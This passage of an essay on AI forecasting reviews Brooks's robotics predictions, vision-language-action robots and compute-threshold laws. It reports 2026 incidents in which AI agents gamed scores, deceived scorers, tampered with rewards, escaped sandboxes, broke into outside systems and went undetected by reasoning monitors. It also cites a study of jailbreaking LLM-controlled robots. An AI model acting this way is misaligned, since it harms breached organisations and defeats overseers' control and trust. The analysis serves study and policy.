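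It is harder to say whose goal the agents were pursuing. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirits in stories who grant wishes in ways nobody wanted. The description fits the British cases and also Anthropic's, in which the company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

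It fits OpenAI's agents less well. Their task was to exploit a particular flaw, and many of them had given up on that. They pursued a passing score instead and would deceive the scorer to get it. Nobody had assigned them this goal, but training may have taught it, because a score is the one thing all the training tasks have in common. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it.

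To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did nothing as severe, and neither did several of the company's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such conduct, but it does not prove that it did so in July, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

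The agents that worked for the "swarm" come closest to having a purpose they did not get from their developers or their training, because they picked it up from other agents' messages. Still, what they collected was meant to help agents pass the test, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe any agent with an aim unrelated to the test.

Whether the agents had goals of their own matters to forecasters because each possibility would lead to trouble under different conditions. If agents merely take a given goal too far, trouble should occur mostly where tasks are nearly impossible and access is loose, and the 93 percent figure from the message board fits that well. People can look for those conditions in advance and remove some of them. An agent with a lasting goal of its own could be dangerous even on an easy task, and it would have a reason to hide from people. Greenblatt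 reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, which for now counts against their having had such goals.

A learned desire for high scores is somewhere in between. An agent could carry it from one task to another, like a goal of its own, but it would probably do the most damage where honest work cannot earn the score. It could also be hard to detect even if the agent is not trying to hide. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors missed what Mythos 5 had done because they, like the model, accepted its argument that everything was simulated.

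### What Brooks got wrong, and one thing he got right

The incidents are most relevant to Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis. The agents had no physical sensors and took no physical action, yet they worked around obstacles for hours and divided labor among hundreds of copies. Etzioni's view that a software environment is real enough to support a complete agent looks much better supported.

Brooks could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, so their grounding may come from those people's experience. He could add that, as with the softbots, an agent's success on a computer is little evidence that it could work in a kitchen. Both replies are reasonable, but neither makes the agents less dangerous, because an agent can reach much of what people value through a command line.

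Brooks's expectation that sensing and movement would develop first also failed here. These agents could write, plan and persuade without being able to move, so anyone who had watched only robots would have had no warning. The incidents don't show whether much smaller models could have done the same.

Brooks's warning against relying on a stored description of the world holds up better. Mythos 5 started with a false description, that it had no internet access, and held on to it through hours of contrary evidence. The loop gave it new information after every command, as Brooks would have wanted, but being situated did not guarantee that it would use the information. A body would not have helped, because the evidence the model needed was already in the text it was reading.

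## Brooks's dated forecasts and the robots of 2026

The forecasts Brooks made around 1990 are hard to score because he gave no dates. On January 1, 2018, he published about forty dated forecasts on cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050.

Brooks thought people habitually underestimate how long a technology takes to spread once someone shows it works, and admitted that he did too. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996. His own rules of thumb would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried no more than about a fifth of any category of traffic.

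Brooks's main rule was to ask how far a technology had already come. If nobody had demonstrated it even in a laboratory, it was "a long, long way off". A prototype was still far from a product, and only things that people already used at scale were likely to improve soon. In August 2026, Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimated that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

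### "No earlier than"

Brooks gave most of his 2018 forecasts as "no earlier than" (NET) a certain year. NET 2028 means that the event will not happen before the start of 2028. He also gave some forecasts a BY date, the year by which he expected the event, and labeled a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

A NET ("no earlier than") forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. It is right even if the event never happens, so anyone who wrote "NET 2050" beside every technology would get an excellent score through pessimism alone. A BY forecast is wrong if the event happens late or never, but only two of the forecasts below have a BY date. Brooks's NET dates were still informative in 2018, because many people disagreed with them. He kept a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026,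 and by his reckoning none had come true.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's account in 2026 | Score on a plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Suction grippers are much better, jointed hands hardly | Open |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration | Right on the demonstration, otherwise open |
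| A robot gives old people physical help with several tasks, such as bathing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | No repeatable demonstration of even one task | Very probably right |
| A robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Right on the demonstration, very probably right on deployment |
| Driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with ten planned for 2026 | Very probably right |
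| A driverless taxi service in part of a major city lets riders choose any pickup and drop-off point | NET 2032 | San Francisco has something that looks like it | Wrong, unless "driverless" excludes remote help |
| People agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Right |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Lab demonstration NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Half achieved | Arguable |

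In July 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) marked three forecasts that run to 2028 as correct, eighteen months early. They concern robots that care for the elderly, robots that deliver packages, and driverless taxis in fifty cities. Brooks reasoned that nobody could yet demonstrate either kind of robot, so nobody would be selling one by the end of 2027. For the taxi forecast to fail, the leading company, Google's Waymo, would have to expand from ten cities to fifty in a single year. These are good arguments, but he would have lost nothing by waiting for the dates, and his score now counts forecasts that could still turn out wrong.

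Brooks also sometimes forgets how his own format works. He wrote that his forecasts of home robots for sale in 2030 and 2035 were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. But a lack of progress makes a NET ("no earlier than") forecast safer, so he was evidently reading the dates as estimates of when the products would arrive. Nearly all his robot forecasts are correct as literally written, though several were too optimistic as estimates of arrival, as he often says himself. He uses the literal reading when he marks a forecast as correct, but treats the date as an estimate when he comments on it.

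The delivery forecast also raises the question of how much human help an autonomous robot may have. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, counts the robots that deliver food in several cities as autonomous. Brooks objects that each delivery involves at least three people: one loads the robot, the customer unloads it, and an operator can take over from a distance. His forecast stands on either view, because these robots don't bring anything inside a house.

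### When is a taxi driverless?

Brooks's forecast about taxis with a free choice of pickup and drop-off points comes closest to a clear miss. At the start of 2025, he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he had predicted. He didn't count himself wrong, because people at a remote center sometimes tell the cars what to do.

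Waymo's cars sometimes need that help to keep moving. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so stopped cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

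But Brooks didn't mention remote helpers in his 2018 forecasts. He stressed an empty driver's seat. He enjoyed a joke about a "driverless" Uber with two people in the front instead of one, and contrasted it with Waymo's unoccupied test cars in Phoenix. He now says that the stricter meaning was implicit, and many people probably understood "driverless" that way. Still, it is hard to show that a forecaster was wrong if he can later add conditions that he says were implicit.

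In July 2026, Brooks relaxed the definition for his forecast about fifty cities by agreeing to count services with remote operators, and that forecast still holds easily. He didn't relax it for the San Francisco service, where doing so would have counted against him. His better defense is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, so riders don't really choose where they start and finish. A single miss is weak evidence, but this one was in the direction that matters most for forecasting danger, since something very like the capability he forecast arrived years before he expected it.

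The later scorecards also give NET (no earlier than) 2021 for the first, more restricted taxi service. The original post has NET 2022, although Brooks says he has not changed the text. The difference doesn't affect his verdict, but it is a reason to check old forecasts against the original.

### The right date and the wrong candidate

Brooks's window for the "next big thing" was 2023 to 2027, and language models arrived at its very start. They fit his description well, even though they are a form of deep learning. When a reader named Yann commented under the original post that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he hadn't meant it would. He expected "a new poster child" for the power of AI, with a new bubble of hype around it, and he said so long before language models became famous.

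At the start of 2023, though, a month after ChatGPT's release, Brooks still thought the next big advance might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He judged the pace of research well, but anyone deciding which systems to watch needs to know which approach will succeed as well as when.

Brooks may have judged his forecast about the conversational agent too harshly. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic, because a language model's only memory is the text in front of it and it would need another form of memory. By then, commercial chatbots could already save notes about a user and consult earlier conversations. He wanted an agent that talks as though it understands "the flow of human worlds", which is a higher standard than the one he set in 2018, so he has redefined his terms to his disadvantage as well as in his favor.

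### Five forecasts for 2036

In March 2025, Brooks added five forecasts, which cover the years 2026 through 2035:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate physical systems directly, like analog machines, and will mostly help with materials and chemistry.
- Self-driving cars in the US will succeed or fail with Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, and how often people have to intervene will decide whether they make money.
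- Robot hands in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared to human hands, and walking humanoids will be too unsafe to have near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems.
- Researchers will try artificial neurons very different from today's, but no clear winner will emerge.
- Language models will need a lot of machinery around them to keep them boxed in, and companies will compete over that machinery.

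The forecast about language models already looks good, since the agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 had first found a way out of OpenAI's box. The forecast about humanoids will be harder to grade because "pathetic" isn't measurable. But Brooks has argued for it in the most detail, and it conflicts directly with what many robotics companies are now trying to do.

### How a language model comes to move an arm

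Most of those companies use some kind of large pretrained model. A common kind is the *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements. Developers start with a transformer that has already learned from text and pictures. They then have people operate robots by remote control and record, at each moment *t*, the camera images *o*ₜ, the instruction ℓ and the command *a*ₜ that the person sent to the motors. Training adjusts the model to make those commands more probable, by raising

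Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ, ℓ)

where π is the probability the model gives to a command. This is the same idea as predicting the next word, with motor commands in place of words. In use, the robot makes a short series of movements, takes new pictures and runs the model again.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that the earlier training teaches the model what a teapot is and that people fill it with water, before the model sees any demonstration of making tea. But the formula rewards resemblance to the demonstrations rather than success at the task. If the robot drifts into a position that no demonstrator was ever in, it has no example to follow.

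This makes unfamiliar settings the main test, and the independent evidence from 2026 is mostly discouraging. Rivière and Denain found that robots picking items in warehouses succeed more than 99 percent of the time, but companies can arrange a warehouse around its robots. In most demonstrations of harder tasks, the robot had trained for one task in one setting. The exceptions were folding laundry and tidying, which models from the company Physical Intelligence could do in unfamiliar homes. No robot had come close to assembling a piece of IKEA furniture, and robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people.

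Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, built a larger test with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Some tasks put up to 25 distracting objects on the table. In another, the robot has to remember what kind of object disappeared along a conveyor belt and later pick out a matching one. They tested 30 systems and wrote that existing systems have limited robustness outside controlled conditions. *Colosseum V2* (2026) attributes the problem to training data, which includes vast numbers of pictures and sentences but comparatively few robot movements. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) warns that high scores on familiar tasks do not establish that a robot can handle new ones.

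Small numbers of trials are another weakness. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) covers more than 800 runs on real robots but includes only one trial of each task variant per model. An older imitation-learning program, tested for comparison, succeeded in 18 percent of familiar cases and 8 percent of unfamiliar ones. That program isn't a vision-language-action model, so its low scores are weak evidence about the newer systems.

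Developers report better results. In *WLA³* (2026), a new model succeeded 81.9 percent of the time when its developers changed the lighting, the background or the position of objects, compared with about 66 percent for an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. But both models had trained on demonstrations of the same six tasks, so the test covered new scenes, not new tasks. Even a much higher success rate might not be enough in a home, where a robot that does fifty chores a day and gets 99 percent of them right would still fail at about one every two days.

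### Does a hand need to feel?

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more demonstrations of the usual kind won't teach humanoid robots dexterity, because they leave out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

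His argument about learning is more original. Brooks says engineers put the data into a suitable form before networks learned to handle speech, images and language, the three successes people often cite as proof that a big enough network can learn anything from raw data. Speech systems usually start from frequency bands, using methods that grew out of work on telephones. Image systems start from a network that detects a pattern wherever it appears in the picture, an arrangement inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models start from text that a program has split into pieces of words. All three benefited from technologies for storing speech, images or language and sending them to other people. Nobody has a comparable technology for touch, and companies such as Tesla and Figure were planning to train humanoids largely on videos of people's hands.

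Brooks also thinks researchers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their systems learn which action to take for each set of sensor readings, whereas he suspects people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The complaint is surprising from the designer of the robot Allen, though he suggests the plan might be a finite state machine, like the modules in Allen's controller.

The best reply came from an experiment by the company Physical Intelligence. Holson, who works with Brooks at the robot maker Robust.AI, had published fifteen household challenges that he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence adapted its latest model to them, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Within about three months its robots, which had no force sensors, had completed 11 of the 15, including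 turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that he "wildly underestimated" such robots. His explanation is that images from a wrist camera show rubber fingertips bending and bread squashing under the knife, and the model can infer the forces from that.

So vision can replace touch in more tasks than Brooks's side expected. The match videos show that a person who learned with touch does badly without it, but as one of Brooks's readers pointed out, a machine that never had touch may learn to use other cues. *A computational counterexample to the need for sophisticated tactile sensing* (Mir and Valero-Cuevas, 2025) makes a related argument based on computer modeling.

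Brooks can still fairly reply that people can reach into a bag, recognize several things by feel and pull out the right one. A camera helps little with this, and Holson agrees that nobody knows how robots will do it. Physical Intelligence also reports an average success rate of only 52 percent. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times more data. Brooks's forecast is about robot hands in actual use, and this evidence doesn't refute it. But Holson has cut his own estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

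Brooks's record gives another reason for caution. In the same essay, he concedes that language models succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", and that this bewildered most researchers, including him. He had expected as firmly as anyone that such grounding would be necessary, and he is again arguing that a learning system lacks the right kind of data. This time he may be right, because language models could make up for what they lacked with an enormous amount of existing text. Brooks's *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* points out that companies have to pay people to produce the data for humanoids.

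### Moravec's paradox

Programs without bodies improved much faster over the same period. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures the share in which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to the company's announcement of the model. That same month, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, which mathematicians had until then failed to prove.

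This contrast is an extreme case of *Moravec's paradox*. In the 1980s Hans Moravec, who pioneered robot maps, observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at checkers or an intelligence test, but very hard to make one match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. One explanation is that perception and movement have evolved in animals for so long that people do these things without noticing how hard they are. This explanation resembles Brooks's argument from evolutionary time and shares some of its weaknesses.

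Physical Intelligence adds an explanation based on data. People don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can really put it into words, so the web contains far more about mathematics than about scrubbing. If this is the main reason, the gap should narrow as companies record more robot movements. Practice is also easier in software. A model can attempt thousands of proofs at once and a program can check them, but somebody has to clean up after each time a robot tries to make a sandwich.

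Brooks agreed with half of the paradox, that sensing and moving are the hard part, and the robots of 2026 support his view. But machines learned to reason while robots still struggled to handle socks. This doesn't strictly disprove his claim that reasoning follows easily from sensing and moving, which remains untested because no robot yet does those as well as an animal. It does show that machines can reason without reaching that level first. Reasoning also wasn't simple to achieve, since it took huge amounts of text and computation.

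The experiment at Physical Intelligence suggests, conversely, that knowing about objects is useful to a robot but doesn't teach it to handle them. When the company adapted an ordinary vision-language model to Holson's tasks without first training it on a wide range of robot data, the model completed none of them. Developers now add movement to a model that already has language, nearly the reverse of the order in which Brooks hoped to build Cog.

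### Falls, force and stolen commands

Clumsy robots can still hurt people. A walking humanoid keeps its balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into its stiff legs, and if it falls, the legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. Brooks notes that the danger grows quickly with size. If a designer doubles every length, the mass increases eight times, and so does the energy needed for the same movements. A fall releases energy in proportion to mass times height, so the larger robot's fall releases sixteen times as much. He advises people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot.

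The usual safety measures don't work well here. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot may fall on someone if its power is cut. Some companies are building lighter humanoids, but these are too weak to support an old person getting out of bed. Holson prefers to put arms and a head on a wheeled base. Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells wheeled robots, but that doesn't change the physics.

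A robot that falls on someone isn't showing dangerous agency, because it isn't pursuing anything. A robot that misreads a situation comes closer. Brooks says that in November 2025 he stood in front of an empty Waymo three times to stop it from squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out. He thought the car had not seen the delivery driver working behind the truck and could have injured him. As cars show, a machine doesn't need dexterous hands to be dangerous. Waymo had more than 1,800 cars in five cities by August 2025, according to an estimate Brooks cites.

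A robot might also misunderstand its instructions when a language model decides what it should do. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose, and that Elon Musk plans a similar role for Grok in Tesla's humanoids. A robot told to clear the table might throw away somebody's medicine, much as a softbot asked to free up disk space might delete a file someone needs. Weld and Etzioni could protect a file by copying it to tape first, but most things in a house can't be backed up.

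Someone could also take over the robot on purpose. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used deceptive prompts to make language models that controlled robots, including a commercially available robot dog, accept harmful commands. According to Brooks, humanoid companies' plans for working in customers' homes all involve a person operating the robot over a remote connection, and an intruder who gained access to that connection could operate the robot too. His own company's warehouse robots have no such connection, and some customers keep them off outside networks.

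The intruder could be an AI agent. None of the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described in 2026 reached a robot, but the agents involved were good at getting into other organizations' servers. If a robot is controlled from a server, breaking into that server may be all an attacker needs to do.

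## Compute thresholds: today's assumption written into rules

Legislators in Europe and the United States had to decide which AI systems to watch before any had done serious harm, and they chose the ones that take the most computation to train. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations such as multiplications, above which a law or policy treats a model as potentially high-risk. The thresholds apply whether or not a system has a body, but in practice only very large networks that learn from text, pictures and code come near them.

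Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can persuade the European Commission otherwise. Negotiators agreed on this threshold in late 2023, when the most capable model on sale was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the threshold.

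California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. He had vetoed a stricter bill with the same threshold in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a good defense of SB 53's approach. It argues that regulators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait, so the law mainly makes companies disclose evidence that later rules can use, and the threshold only determines which companies must disclose it.

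New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. The final version instead follows California's definitions and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts small companies, but also any laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and has no sales.

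| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers | Any that put such a model on the EU market | Any that train such a model, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
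| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. California has no such power, and a state department can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

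### How to count the operations

A common estimate of training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (mostly the weights on the network's connections) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how every weight should change takes about four more operations.

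Meta reported in 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half of California's.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has more parameters, 671 billion, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which in one experiment raised the share of problems it solved on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent. The resulting model, R1, performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model in January 2025, and DeepSeek estimated that the extra training cost roughly a twentieth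 as much as the original training. R1 therefore seems to have matched the leading models of its time without reaching either threshold.

The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which both laws count, and computation at the time of use, which neither counts. Running a model takes about 2*N* operations per token. The real figures are not public, but if each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board in July 2026 had processed 10 million tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1, together they would have used about 10²² operations, roughly 1/4,000 of what the training took. Once a model exists, an attack by hundreds of agents therefore takes little additional computation.

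Tools and access do not add to a model's training compute. During Anthropic's tests, models broke into systems through an internet connection that someone had left open, and they could not have done so without it.

Training methods also improve. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* describes how better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold will then miss models as capable as those it once covered, so a legislature has to keep lowering it to cover the same abilities.

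This may already be happening in California. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and called it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the models Anthropic released that year, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10²⁶. Nesov guessed that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below it. If so, Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into a real company's systems during a test, does not count as a frontier model under California's definition. The guess comes from an outsider, and Anthropic would still have duties because of its larger models.

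### A limit based on prediction

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track a different measure, how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining (Pachocki, 2026). A model with a *perplexity* of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing among 10 equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction error, also called the loss.

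According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.1 equally likely options instead of 2.7.

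Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed *common limits*, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wanted laboratories to agree on such limits.

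Perplexity has an advantage over a count of operations, because it falls when methods improve as well as when computers get bigger. But it is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 900. If the first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its error is 0.90 per token. If the second splits it into 1,200, its error is 0.75 per token, so it appears to have passed the point where OpenAI saw its mathematical breakthroughs. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but companies also test on different texts.

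On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve, called loss "an excellent research tool" and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them: loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds; developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training and format the test; and a cap on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. To support the first point, Kaplan cited models with similar losses but very different scores on a general capability index.

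| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The table counts against using perplexity as the sole measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but ranks third in capability, and o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, which shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length.

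Perplexity is even less informative about conduct. If OpenAI is right that reinforcement learning had strengthened its agents' cheating before they attacked Hugging Face, the habit came from a stage of training that perplexity doesn't measure. Pachocki's words "and other measurements" allow for measures that correct for this. Kaplan wants to use several measures together, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to define, and nobody can calculate them before training a model.

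### Where the law meets an escaping agent

The break-ins of 2026 were the first real test of whether such rules apply when an agent does harm. Regulators already knew both companies involved well, so the thresholds had covered the right developers. Europe's AI Office could enforce the Act only from August 2. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

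Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January. Publicly, it confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Another clause exempts testing before release, unless it takes place "in real world conditions". An agent that escapes a simulated network does reach the real world, but nobody planned to test it there. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover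 the incidents. However, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's argument seems stronger for a model already on sale. If Opus 4.7 was on the market when Anthropic tested it, the Act covered that model's risks wherever they appeared. For an unreleased model, the lawyers have a strong case on the text, but the result is perverse because the company has usually loosened the restraints on such a model and outsiders know the least about it.

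California's law does cover large developers' internal use of their models to some extent. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, in the state's view, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for reporting. A critical incident generally requires a death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or a billion dollars in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A few hundred rows of a company's data fall far short of these thresholds, as does the deletion of PocketOS's database, which happened to a paying customer long after release.

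A law can therefore cover the right developers and still not require a report when an agent first breaks into a system. Small incidents are the most useful to forecasters, because people can learn from them while the harm is still limited. If SB 53 is meant to collect evidence, requiring reports only for catastrophes defeats that purpose.

Californian officials are trying to make the rules apply earlier in AI development. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to AI that improves itself, and require monthly safety reports that outsiders verify. Such a rule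 would apply to how a company uses its computers rather than to a finished model, so it would take effect before release. It assumes even more strongly that the danger will come from the largest laboratories.

### Why watch the largest models?

Pachocki states that belief in its purest form. In his view, the many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a system to predict a very large body of data. Pretraining determines how much ability a model has, and reinforcement learning and tools determine how much of it people can use. New and surprising abilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first in the models that predict best, which only a few companies can afford to build.

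The events of 2026 fit this well. The known break-ins all involved models from two leading laboratories, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through a simulated company network on every attempt, while an older model had failed every time. Unlike a robot, a language model can use almost any system that people operate by typing, and a company can run a thousand copies of it in an afternoon.

Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. Computation is one of the few things about a model that people can estimate before it exists, and a cluster of a hundred thousand chips is hard to hide. Regulating dangerous agency directly would mean waiting until someone had built the agent and seen what it did.

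The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the laboratories that found break-ins were the ones that searched for them. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts, but a small developer with a careless agent may never have looked, or may not have told anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky also responded to OpenAI's graph, remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A measure that shows new abilities are coming, but not which ones, is useful mostly as a reason to slow down and test.

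A first serious harm from a model well behind the leaders would count heavily against the assumption, particularly if that model had abilities that the leaders' models lacked at a similar size. Pachocki's version would be weakened if developers reached 0.68 and found nothing new. Today's laws would apply to the developer of the system he describes, but with the gaps in timing that the European inquiry has exposed.

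### LeCun's planners

Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first practical neural networks for vision, thinks the largest language models are the wrong thing to watch because they are a dead end. At Davos in January 2025, he said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use them as "the central component of an AI system". He also thought the coming decade might be the decade of robotics. In late 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs on this premise.

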